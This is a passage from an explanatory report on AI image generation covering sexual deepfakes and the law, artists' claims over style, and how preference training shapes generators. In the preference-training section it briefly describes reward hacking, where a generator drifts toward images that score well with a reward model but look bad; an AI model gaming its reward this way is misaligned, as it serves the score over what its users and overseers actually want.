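| Story and Jenkins: tampering | Probably doesn't apply | Applies, less strongly | Applies if it changes how others see her |
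| Rini and Cohen: virtual domination | Applies | Applies | Weaker without a sexual act |
| Rini and Cohen: forced speech | Doesn't apply | Applies if she still has to respond | Applies if she has to respond |
| Benn: consent to creation | Applies | Applies | Applies if viewers are likely to treat it as pornography |

A label would fix most of what is wrong with the protein-powder advertisement, but by any of these arguments it would not excuse a sexual picture. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, likewise argues that the main harm comes from making and circulating the image without consent, whether or not it fools anyone.

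Suggestive pictures are the hardest to classify. Benn borrows a definition on which an image is pornography if most of its intended audience can be expected to use it as pornography. The same nude of Marilyn Monroe could then be pornography in *Hustler* but not in *Life*, and a beach snapshot becomes pornography when someone posts it on a hard-core site. The coworker's swimsuit edit would need the colleague's consent if he made it for sexual interest, but perhaps not if he made it as an office joke. De Ruiter (2021) handles the joke better by asking whether the person would object to how the picture portrays her. De Ruiter also considers whether the picture deceives viewers and why someone made it. But people object to unflattering cartoons too, so objection alone can't explain why sexual pictures deserve stricter rules.

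Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, argues that people who accept online sex work, such as selling sexual pictures of yourself, are inconsistent if they judge pornographic deepfakes worse than other deepfakes. Pointing to consent doesn't fully answer his argument, because non-sexual deepfakes may also be made without consent.

An act that people may freely agree to can still be a grave wrong without their consent. Operating on someone without consent, for example, is much worse than combing their hair without it. Räsänen could reply that a scalpel does obvious damage and a picture doesn't, so it is important to know what sexual fakes do to the people in them.

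### What surveys have found

The largest survey of attitudes, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), covered 16,693 adults in ten countries, including Australia, Mexico, Poland, South Korea and the United States, in May and June 2023. Respondents rated acts from −2 (definitely should not be a crime) to 2 (definitely should be). Every act involving deepfake pornography had an average rating above zero in every country.

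Respondents cared a good deal about exposure, rating sharing a deepfake of an ordinary person 0.68 points higher than viewing one. They rated secretly filming or photographing someone 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake, which suggests that many people think real spying makes the wrong worse, as Benn's critics would expect. Ratings were almost the same whether or not the victim was a celebrity. Asked whether people "shouldn't get upset" about a fake video of themselves, respondents averaged between 1.4 and 1.8 on a seven-point scale where 1 meant strong disagreement.

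*Violation of my body* (2024) surveyed 315 people in the United States about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves. They strongly opposed making such deepfakes and opposed sharing them even more, especially if the picture showed a sexual act. Some were more tolerant of people who only sought out such content. Respondents' answers also depended on their relationship to the imagined creator.

In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) ran a survey experiment with a representative sample of American adults. Labeling a non-pornographic deepfake as fictional made it seem much less wrongful to respondents, but the same label made no difference for a pornographic one. Kugler and Pace conclude that American courts should treat sexual deepfakes like real intimate images shared without consent, and not like defamation, which depends on a false claim.

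More recent surveys show less agreement. *It's still abuse* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026) presented short scenarios to 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States, and found that judgments varied with who the target was, the relationship involved and how the picture was used. Crest Advisory (2025) surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales for the police. About a quarter either accepted making, viewing, sharing or selling sexual deepfakes without consent or felt neutral about it. Paul, reporting for the broadcaster LBC, wrote that one in four saw nothing wrong with sharing them. That overstates the result, because the figure includes people who felt neutral.

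The surveys undercut a common excuse for making an ordinary deepfake, which is that the person in it wouldn't mind. But none of this settles whether Öhman's perfectly private deepfake is wrong.

### What happens to the people depicted

Breeze Liu learned from a friend that someone had put her face on pornographic images. Stall's *From Consent to Control* quotes her on seeing how many people had viewed them: "I just didn't want to live anymore". The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub went to the hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations after a fake sexual video of her spread online and strangers messaged to ask her rates. Rini and Cohen worry about fakes that force people to speak, but Ayyub said afterward that she had also censored herself a good deal.

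These are severe cases, and both involve images that many people saw. Umbach and colleagues review research on intimate images more broadly, which links their abuse to poorer mental health, damaged careers and withdrawal from other people. Much less is known about images that never circulate, partly because the people in them seldom find out. Discovery alone can cause panic, as it did for the woman who learned about the Minnesota man's undistributed files.

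For the same reason, nobody knows how common these images are. In the ten-country survey, 2.2% of respondents said they had been victims of deepfake pornography. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as the share of people who had fakes made of them, but the figure also counts posting and threats, and only 1.2% reported that someone had created a fake of them. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) notes that such figures may be too low, because people can't report images they don't know about. The survey for the police in England and Wales put the share at 7%, according to Paul, though it asked different questions and covered a later period.

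People who make the images often see them as harmless. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of more than 7,000 people in which 3.2% admitted making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography* (Le and Döring, 2026) examines Reddit discussions started by perpetrators, victims and bystanders. Many replies offered support, but others played down the harm or showed more interest in the technology.

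### When nobody in the picture objects

Most of these objections disappear if the picture shows no real person, or only people who agreed to it. A novelist who wants an explicit illustration of two invented adults and a couple who make erotic pictures of themselves for each other aren't misusing anyone's identity. Adults may legally draw, write and buy erotica in most democracies. A company that refuses all of it is deciding what its customers may enjoy in private, and its filters will probably also block life drawing and medical illustration. In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, on the principle of treating "adult users like adults". OpenAI later postponed the plan.

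Öhman's concern about the practice might extend to some of these pictures, but it would also extend to much ordinary pornography. An invented face could also resemble a real woman by chance. Benn discusses a similar example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant accidentally traces Winston Churchill's face in the sand. The ant hasn't depicted Churchill, because nothing connects him to the drawing. A generated face is less clear-cut, since the model learned from photographs of real people.

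Image providers have mostly been stricter than this reasoning requires. Google's generative AI policy prohibits content made for pornography or sexual gratification, though it can allow educational and artistic uses, and separately prohibits non-consensual intimate images. Midjourney's guidelines prohibit all nudity and sexual imagery. OpenAI restricts erotic images and prohibits sexual deepfakes. xAI has allowed more, and in 2025 it added a "spicy" setting for adult content to Grok's image tool. Its policy forbids pornographic depictions of real people. In January 2026, after a public outcry over edited photos of women, it said it would also stop Grok on X from putting real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

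If a provider bans all sexual images, it doesn't have to work out whether a face is invented, but every adult who wants a harmless picture has to go without. A ban limited to real people blocks far fewer harmless pictures, though it also stops some people who consent to being shown. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined 50,041 public conversations on X in which people asked Grok for images. It confirmed 1,526 in which a user explicitly requested a sexual or intimate fake and got one. In 57 of those, the user claimed to be the person shown, but the researchers had no way to check.

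Grok can't check either, and a box ticked by the requester would be even weaker evidence here than for an ordinary portrait. Benn argues that nobody can consent to a sexual image on someone else's behalf, and that agreeing to a website's terms of service doesn't count as consent to one. Someone who wants a nude of herself can take one with her phone, so she loses little if Grok refuses.

Satire is a harder exception. In 2016 an art collective put up naked statues of Donald Trump in several American cities, and a rule against all nudes of real people would forbid even a picture of one of those statues. Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, considers whether people who make intimate fakes and present them as parody should be liable for breach of privacy. A photorealistic sex scene seems to add little to a political joke that a crude cartoon couldn't, and it harms the person depicted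 far more. Providers could reasonably allow the cartoon and refuse the sex scene.

### Where the line falls

Nudity is the easiest standard to apply, because people and classifiers can identify it fairly consistently. American federal law defines an intimate image as one that shows uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or adult female nipples, or sexually explicit conduct. Under that definition, the colleague has no grounds to complain about a picture of herself in lingerie.

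English law goes further. It covers images of sexual acts, and it treats breasts, buttocks or genitals as exposed if only underwear covers them or if they show through wet or transparent clothing. Swimwear is less certain, because a bikini covers about as much as underwear but people wear it in front of strangers. Australia's Online Safety Act also protects a person who always wears religious or cultural clothing in public, such as a headscarf, from images that show her without it, so an image can be intimate even if most viewers would see nothing sexual in it.

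A rule limited to nudity misses edits that degrade someone who is still clothed. A requester could leave the colleague's jacket on and put her on her knees, add a collar and leash, or smear her face with something that looks like semen. The American definition includes sexual fluids, so it might cover the last edit. Each edit would embarrass her more at work than a tasteful nude of an unnamed woman would embarrass anyone, and she might have to explain a picture she had nothing to do with.

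Banning every suggestive picture would be too strict. Swimmers need photos for their team's website, and a filter shouldn't block a woman from retouching her own holiday pictures because she is wearing a bikini. For uploaded photos, the provider can learn more from what the edit changed than from how much skin the result shows. Brightening a beach photo leaves the woman as she chose to appear, but turning a jacket into a swimsuit or giving her a sexual pose doesn't. This test wouldn't help with pictures made from a name alone, because there is no original to compare.

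### Whom the law binds

The main laws differ in who has to obey them. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a non-consensual intimate image, including a realistic fake, subject to conditions such as harm to the person shown. Since May 2026, it has also required websites and apps that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rules.

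The Act doesn't punish a requester who makes an image and keeps it, and it doesn't directly regulate the generator. It covers a fake only if a reasonable person couldn't distinguish it from an authentic image. Someone could therefore argue that a prominent label takes a picture outside the law, although Kugler and Pace found that labels didn't make people consider sexual fakes less wrong.

The law in England and Wales applies to the requester earlier. Sharing intimate fakes was already an offence under changes made by the Online Safety Act 2023. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of intentionally creating a realistic intimate image of an adult without consent, and of requesting one, and both have applied since February 2026. Neither requires anyone to share the image, and a person can commit the requesting offence even if the image is never made. The law therefore treats Öhman's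 private deepfake as a crime, though the police would have to learn that it exists before they could act.

The British government has also moved against the toolmakers, adding a ban on creating or supplying nudification tools to its Crime and Policing Bill. Punishing requesters one at a time does little to curb such a large business. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, investigators found nudifier apps in Apple's and Google's stores with more than 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, some of which went to Apple and Google.

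The European Union took the same approach in an amendment to its AI Act. Since December 2026, the amendment has prohibited AI systems that produce intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers companies that sell a tool for this purpose or release a general image generator without reasonable safeguards against such images. It also applies to organizations that use such systems, but the AI Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If a man uses one of these tools at home to make a fake nude from a colleague's photo, the EU ban applies to the company that supplied the tool, and he may still be liable under his own country's criminal law.

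There isn't much evidence yet that such laws deter people. Umbach and colleagues found that respondents in countries with specific laws still reported making these images and appearing in them, and victimization was highest in Australia, at 3.7%. But the survey was from 2023, before any of these newer rules applied, and people in countries with laws may be more likely to recognize what happened to them as abuse. Rules for toolmakers also work differently from threats of punishment, since a generator that refuses the request stops even someone who has never heard of the law.

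## Does an artist have a claim over a style?

The coworker's last request was for a portrait of the colleague in the style of a living illustrator. Unlike the colleague, whose face is in the picture, the illustrator can base a claim only on a way of drawing, such as thick outlines, pale washes and hands that are a little too large. Copyright law generally lets anyone use a way of drawing. Some AI companies still refuse to imitate living artists, and artists, film studios and a photo agency have sued AI companies.

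### Four ways to use an artist's work

Suppose the illustrator made her name with a picture-book fox in a yellow raincoat. A requester can use her work in four ways, which arguments about AI art often run together:

| What the requester does | Example | Usual position in US copyright law |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a work | Gets a near-duplicate of her book cover | Infringement, unless an exception applies |
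| Reproduces a character | Gets her fox riding a bicycle, a scene she never drew | Infringement, if the character is distinctive enough |
| Imitates a style | Gets a new portrait with her outlines and colors | Lawful |
| Uses her name in a prompt | Types her name after "in the style of" | Not an infringement in itself |

One request can involve several of these. Someone who types her name hoping for her style may get the fox as well, because the model has learned that they go together. Someone else may get her style by describing the outlines and washes, without typing her name. Training is a separate matter, because the developer copies her pictures to build the model before anyone requests an image.

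### Why copyright leaves style free

American copyright law protects a work's particular expression, but not the ideas and methods behind it. A cover showing a fox waiting at a bus stop is expression. Drawing animals in rainwear with thick outlines is closer to a method, which anyone may adopt. Most other countries have a similar rule.

Other artists benefit most from the freedom to use an existing style. Copyright usually lasts for the artist's life plus 70 years, so if it covered style, the first painter to build a landscape out of dabs of color could have stopped everyone else from painting Impressionist pictures for a century. Courts would also have to decide who had a style first. Pablo Picasso and Georges Braque developed Cubism together, and even specialists can find some of their pictures from around 1911 hard to tell apart.

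Courts give style some weight. In 1976 Saul Steinberg drew a *New Yorker* cover on which Manhattan fills the foreground and the rest of the world shrinks to a strip behind it. A poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* later used the same idea. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), a federal court ruled for Steinberg. Nobody can own the idea of a New Yorker's lopsided map, but the poster also copied details of his buildings and his sketchy manner, and the court called style "one ingredient of 'expression'". A close match in style can therefore support a claim that someone copied a particular picture, but the artist has to identify that picture.

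In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered whether a new federal law on digital replicas should also cover artistic style. It took artists' concerns seriously but declined to recommend including style in the law.

### What an artist can still lose

The illustrator can lose paid work, for example when a publisher generates a book cover instead of hiring her.

In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members. Of the illustrators who replied, 26% said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 37% said their income from illustration had fallen in value because of it. Worried members may have been more likely to reply, and illustrators can't always know why a client stopped hiring them. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu avoided both problems in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025) by counting job posts on a freelancing platform. After image generators came out, posts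 for image creation fell by about 17% compared with posts for work that AI affected less.

This is fairly good evidence that illustrators lose work to generators, but we can learn little from it about style imitation in particular. Many of those clients may have wanted a cheap picture that didn't imitate any particular artist.

An artist can also lose control of the search results for their name. The name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of dragons and battles, was popular in early Stable Diffusion prompts. He told *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that a search for his name had turned up pictures he hadn't made. Artists can lose work this way, because art directors often look people up before hiring them.

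*Stylebreeder* (2024) counted artists' names in a large collection of user prompts and found the Russian illustrator Ilya Kuvshinov in 208,000 of them. If users posted one picture with his name attached for every hundred of those prompts, that would add about 2,000 pictures he didn't make.

Artists also lose credit. A painter who borrows from another usually knows it and can give credit, but someone who requests an image may have no idea whose work shaped it. A 3D artist in Los Angeles sued Meta for allegedly removing copyright management information, such as the artist's name, from art used to train AI. A federal judge dismissed the suit in August 2026 but let the artist try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. Even if the artist wins, the ruling would concern credit on the training pictures, not on generated ones.

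### Learning from artists and training on them

The requester's best argument is that all artists learn by imitation. Students copy paintings in museums, and the illustrator surely got her thick outlines from somebody. Few people think she owes that person anything. If the coworker had studied her books for a year and then drawn the portrait himself, she would have no complaint, and it isn't obvious why using a machine should change that.

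One reply is that a generator imitates instantly and for any number of people. A human imitator needs months or years of practice and can then fill only a few orders a week. Her own habits also shape the work, which is one way new styles begin. The law could leave style free without much harm partly because imitation was slow. This reply is strong when the question is whether illustrators can make a living, but weak as an objection to generating any single portrait. It may also prove too much, because photography quickly took over work that portrait painters had done slowly, and hardly anyone thinks photographers should have asked the painters' permission.

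Artists can also reply that the generator learned from their own pictures. An image model needs pictures to learn from, and developers have often copied them without asking, whereas a camera didn't need painted miniatures to work. A student also looks at the illustrator's drawings without asking, but doesn't normally copy all of them into a commercial product that competes with the illustrator.

One of these replies can apply without the other. Suppose a company paid ten painters to work in the illustrator's style and trained a model only on their pictures. The company would have copied none of her work, so she could no longer complain about the training, but she might lose commissions just as fast. If she would still object, her real complaint is about scale, but if she would accept that model, she mainly wants payment or a say in how developers use her drawings.

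The Copyright Office argued in a pre-publication report on AI training, released in May 2025, that a flood of pictures in a similar style can harm the market for an artist's work even if none of them copies a particular picture. Courts could count that harm against a developer that relies on fair use, the exception that permits some unlicensed copying. On this view, a user may lawfully imitate a style, but the imitation helps show that the training was unlawful. Federal judges have disagreed about this theory in cases about books.

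The requester's case is strongest for a style that belongs to a whole movement or to an artist who died long ago, since Monet cannot lose work to a generated Impressionist garden. It is weakest when the model learned from a working illustrator's pictures and the requester wants the kind of picture she sells.

### What companies allow

When OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, it acknowledged that artists' names in prompts could produce pictures resembling their work, and that this worried creative people. OpenAI "opted to take a conservative approach" and made the generator refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist. It described this approach as specific to that version, while it learned how creative people used the tool.

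Users spent the following days turning their photos into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* reports that Sam Altman did the same to his profile picture on X. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI said it still blocked artists' names but allowed studio styles so that fans could make creative work. ChatGPT sometimes blocked Ghibli requests anyway.

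When a user asks for a picture in an artist's style, ChatGPT's refusal depends more on the artist's name than on how the picture would look. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions*, includes a refusal for a picture in the style of Alex Webb, a living photographer. ChatGPT suggested describing the look in adjectives and photography terms instead. This is consistent with copyright law, since Webb doesn't own a look such as hazy golden light, but it means the rule protects his name better than his style.

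OpenAI's current position is unclear. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 doesn't mention artists' styles. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* reports that OpenAI's announcement promoted the model's better fidelity to manga, pixel art and "other distinctive visual languages". This doesn't prove that OpenAI dropped the refusal, but an artist couldn't tell from the card whether it still applied.

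Adobe Stock, a marketplace where contributors sell pictures, has a much broader rule. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bans artists' names, the names of creative works, and phrases such as "in the style of" and "inspired by" from the titles, keywords and prompts of generated pictures. The rule makes no exception for dead artists. Other illustrations may refer to an artist if the contributor submits them for editorial use.

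Keeping artists' names out of titles and keywords protects their search results, because a buyer who looks for Banksy won't find machine-made substitutes under his name. The ban on names in prompts is harder to enforce. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a platform that can't see the original prompt has no clear way to detect a violation.

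Midjourney and Google rely on general rules about intellectual property. In its terms, Midjourney has warned users that it will seek to recover any money it loses because they knowingly infringed someone's rights. But it has no general ban on artists' names, and in 2024 it added a feature that imitates the look of a picture the user supplies. Google's generative AI policy forbids violating other people's intellectual property rights and has no separate rule for style. Since imitating a style usually isn't infringement, these rules give the illustrator little protection beyond what she already has under copyright law.

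### A living artist or a studio?

The best defense of OpenAI's distinction is that a studio loses less than an individual artist when its style is copied. Ghibli sells films and merchandise, so a family photo redrawn in its style takes little business from it, whereas the same photo redrawn in the illustrator's style replaces what she sells. A big studio can also afford lawyers, and many people created its look, which makes it more like a genre than one person's style.

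Ghibli is an awkward example, though, because many viewers see its style as that of Hayao Miyazaki, its living co-founder. It seems odd to refuse a request that names him but accept one that names his studio. During the trend, people shared a clip in which Miyazaki calls an AI animation "an insult to life itself". He was responding in 2016 to a demonstration of a crawling, zombie-like figure, so the clip is weak evidence of what he thinks about Ghibli-style family portraits.

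The distinction also gives odd results elsewhere. A studio's painters and animators are living artists too. Three illustrators who sell pet portraits under a shared studio name could get no protection, while a painter whose canvases sell for millions would.

The rule is still defensible as a rough one. Many living artists with recognizable names depend on commissions, and a filter can check a name much more easily than it can estimate lost income. OpenAI could fix the worst results by letting small studios request the refusal that individual artists get automatically. This would only help studios that knew they could ask, which is the usual weakness of an opt-out.

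### How researchers measure style

To judge the picture instead of the prompt, a company would need to measure how closely the picture resembles an artist's work. Researchers often use Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD), which Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*. The paper defines style as the overall characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or movement, including color, brushwork, composition and perspective.

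To build a training set, they took 12 million captioned web images and searched the captions for about 5,600 terms naming artists, materials and movements. They removed near-duplicate images and terms too common to identify a style, such as "photograph". This left 511,921 images with 3,840 style tags.

They then trained a neural network to turn each image into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The similarity *s* of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and it equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. For two images *i* and *j* that share a tag, training tries to make this quantity small:

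−log [ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ / τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ / τ) ]

The sum is over the images the network compares with *i* in one training step. The constant τ, set to 0.1, magnifies differences between the scores. The quantity is small when *j* is much closer to *i* than the other images are. Over many steps, works with the same tag end up near each other.

The network also trains on pairs of altered versions of one image, learning to give both versions similar vectors. CSD only flips, rotates and resizes the image. Image-recognition systems commonly use blurring and color changes so that they learn to recognize a dog in any light, but those changes would teach a network to ignore style. The training on pairs counts for a fifth as much as the training with tags.

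The researchers score a generated picture by comparing its vector with the average vector of an artist's paintings. After reviewing results for 96 artists, they suggested that a score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. Images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored low for Rutkowski's style. The researchers learned only afterward that the developers had left his work out of that version's training data, so the low score is fairly convincing evidence that the method works.

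CSD is much less reliable at naming the artist. In a test on paintings by 1,119 artists, its closest match was by the right artist about 65% of the time, compared with 0.09% by chance. It confused Monet with Alfred Sisley, and Picasso with Braque. Thirty untrained people did worse than most of the automated methods on a smaller test, so a moderator judging by eye probably wouldn't do better. On pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from real users' prompts, CSD's top match had the right style tag less than 6% of the time.

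*DiffSim* (2024) uses a diffusion model's internal features to try to capture finer differences. The main difficulty would remain even with a better measure, because a high score, such as a Sisley painting would get against Monet's work, shows resemblance but not where it came from.

Filtering names has limits too. Su and colleagues found that 74.5% of 10,000 Midjourney prompts named no artist, 14.7% named one and 10.8% named several. Most of the prompts without a name probably weren't trying to imitate a particular artist, but a name filter would miss those that were.

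Su and colleagues also found that a name has less effect in a long, detailed prompt than in a short one. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that complex prompts lead to more style copying, but they also report that, with real users' prompts, visible copying typically occurred only when the prompts were short. Su and colleagues' larger comparison supports the second finding.

Su and colleagues found that artists' names in prompts often had little or no effect on two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, perhaps because the developers had filtered the training data. They thought these models might still reproduce a style that a user described in words, but they didn't measure this. A generator may also be able to copy a style from an example. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* describes a model that trained on a vast variety of styles and can learn from images that users upload.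 Blocking only an artist's name will probably protect the artist less as models get better at following descriptions and examples. A developer can also try to erase the style from the model's weights.

### Altering pictures before posting them

Artists can take some precautions themselves. Glaze, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2023, makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. People barely notice the changes, but a model fine-tuned on the picture should learn a different style from the one people see. Other tools interfere with the model in different ways. With all of these tools, stronger changes protect better but are easier to see.

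These tools protect some pictures far better than others. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six methods, not including Glaze, on 300 artworks in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* They fine-tuned a model on each altered picture and checked how well it imitated the original. If one method protected an artwork poorly, the others usually did too.

Kang and colleagues used human raters to set their pass mark at the point where about half of the generated images had lost the style or were too distorted to use. When they applied one method and strength to every artwork, 17.8% failed on a CSD-based score, including nearly half of the hardest quarter. Choosing the method and strength for each artwork cut the overall failure rate to 3.8%. With a stricter pass mark, 22.8% still failed, even though the alterations could be more visible.

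*StyleProtect* (2025) also uses CSD to judge its results and counts a lower score as better protection. An imitation with a lower score may still be useful to a client, so the raters' judgments are the better guide.

These alterations generally make casual imitation harder but don't guarantee protection. A determined imitator can remove much of their effect, and Kang and colleagues found that after such removal, no setting protected many of the artworks. The tools also can't protect copies that people have already downloaded, and one artwork can be enough to imitate a style.

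### What the lawsuits can settle

By early December 2026, no court had ruled that an artist owns a style, and the three best-known cases about image generators mostly concern other issues. *Andersen v. Stability AI* comes closest to addressing style. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists filed it in California in January 2023, and the defendants are now Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the copyright claims continue. The artists argue that the companies copied their works for training and that the models contain copies.

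Orrick also allowed claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. The artists say that Midjourney promoted a list of more than 4,700 artists whose styles it could imitate, and that the list suggested they endorsed the product. They also claim trade dress, a distinctive look that buyers use to recognize who made something. If that claim succeeded, some artists could get limited protection for a recognizable look. But Orrick has decided only that the claims are plausible enough to continue.

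In September 2026 Judge Orrick moved the hearing on summary judgment and class certification in the artists' case to September 29, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). He has not set a trial date.

*Disney and Universal v. Midjourney*, filed in June 2025, is mainly about characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek. The court has since combined it with a similar case by Warner Bros. A win for the studios could make Midjourney liable for pictures of Shrek, but it wouldn't stop anyone from generating a new ogre in the same style of computer animation.

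In September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a plan for Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a full copy of the data behind versions 4 to 8 of its image model, as PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports. The court had not yet ruled on Midjourney's July request to reject the claim that it contributes to infringement by its users. Midjourney had cited a March Supreme Court ruling about internet providers. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

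*Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that Midjourney has also asked the court to make the studios reveal how they use AI themselves. The answer might embarrass the studios, but it wouldn't affect their ownership of characters such as Shrek.

*Getty Images v. Stability AI* is the only one of the three that has gone to trial. Getty, a photo agency, accused Stability AI of using millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. The judge, Smith (2025), writes in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* that Getty dropped much of its case before she could decide it. Getty dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and the claim about generated pictures because Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced them.

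Getty still argued that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. Smith rejected that argument in November 2025. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her finding that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are the product of patterns learned in training. If courts elsewhere agreed, artists would find it harder to argue that a model contains their pictures just because it can imitate their style.

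Getty won a small part of its trademark claim because early versions of Stable Diffusion put imitation iStock watermarks on some pictures, as New Law Journal's *NLJ this week* explains. An illustrator whose signature appeared on generated pictures might try a similar argument about her name, but it wouldn't cover her outlines or colors.

In December 2025 Smith let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a question she said no court had considered for an AI model. Her order, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), also makes clear that she did not rule on the claims Getty had abandoned. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Its ruling could affect whether companies can offer models in Britain that they trained abroad on unlicensed pictures,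 but it won't decide whether they may train on such pictures in Britain or whether anyone can own a style.

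## What does training on user preferences teach an image generator?

Laws and company policies limit what an image generator may produce, but many pictures within those limits could satisfy the same request, and training determines which one the requester gets. Developers usually train a model on captioned images first, and many then adjust it toward the pictures people pick when comparing two. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that of the 18 generators on a popular ranking of open-weight models in August 2026, ten had gone through preference training, three had not, and the documentation for the other five was unclear on this point.

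This training fixes many defects that bother everyone. Older generators often drew people with extra fingers or a third leg, and the person portrayed has as much reason to dislike that as the person who requested the image. The training becomes a problem when the two want different pictures, because its data includes only choices made by requesters or people standing in for them.

### From a choice to a score

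*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web app built to collect such choices. A user typed a prompt, saw two pictures, and clicked the better one or declared a tie. The app then swapped the rejected picture for a new one and the user chose again. The researchers recruited users through social media and trained a model on 583,747 of these comparisons, made by 4,375 people. Every user agreed to share their prompts and choices, but the app had no step for consulting anyone a picture might show.

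A reward model turns such choices into a score for any picture. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 to predict the winner of a contest from the strengths of the competitors. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two images made for the same request, the predicted chance that a person picks A is

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−[*r*(A) − *r*(B)]))

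Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. During training, a program adjusts the reward model to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = −log P(chosen image beats rejected image)

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this loss for their reward model in *ImageReward*. Kirstain and colleagues trained their reward model, PickScore, on their own data with an equivalent loss that treats a tie as half a win for each image.

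Suppose the coworker asks again for the protein-powder advertisement and gets two versions. Image A looks exactly like the colleague, while the face in image B could be anyone's. He wants a face that his customers know, so he picks A. If the reward model had scored both images 0, the loss is 0.69. Raising A's score to 1 while B's stays at 0 cuts the loss to 0.31, so training raises A's score relative to B's. The colleague would much rather he had used B, or neither, but the loss doesn't include her preference.

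PickScore predicted users' choices on new prompts with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers. Kirstain et al. point out that the task was hard for them because they didn't know what the user had in mind. The user's own choice counted as the correct answer, so an outsider who disagreed with it was marked wrong. The more recent *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits the requester even more closely by building separate reward models for individual people, using the choices of the 631 most active Pick-a-Pic users.

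### From a score to a different generator

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate several images and keep the one with the highest score, as *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) explains. This does not change the generator's weights. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts, varying the starting noise and adding words such as "breathtaking" to some prompts. Human judges preferred the image that the reward model PickScore ranked highest to an ordinary image 71.4% of the time.

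Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so that the generator produces high-scoring images on the first try. The usual goal is to maximize

average *r*(*x*, *c*) − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

Here *x* is an image, *c* is the request, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's output has moved from the original's. The constant β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without a restraint like this, a generator tends to drift toward pictures that score well but look bad, which is called reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that widely used reward models each introduce their own biases and all fail to penalize structural errors in the picture.

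The best possible solution to this trade-off has a simple form. The new model produces each image with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(*r* ÷ β)

If the original generator made images A and B equally often, and A now scores 1 and B scores 0, the trained generator makes A 73% of the time with β = 1 and 88% of the time with β = 0.5. Because the coworker preferred a recognizable face, the generator also makes that face more often for the next person who makes a similar request.

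Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model. Its inventors turned the last formula around, so that the score of an image becomes β times the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is to produce it than the original was, plus a constant that depends only on the request. The constant cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. The loss for a winning image *w* and a losing image *l* is then

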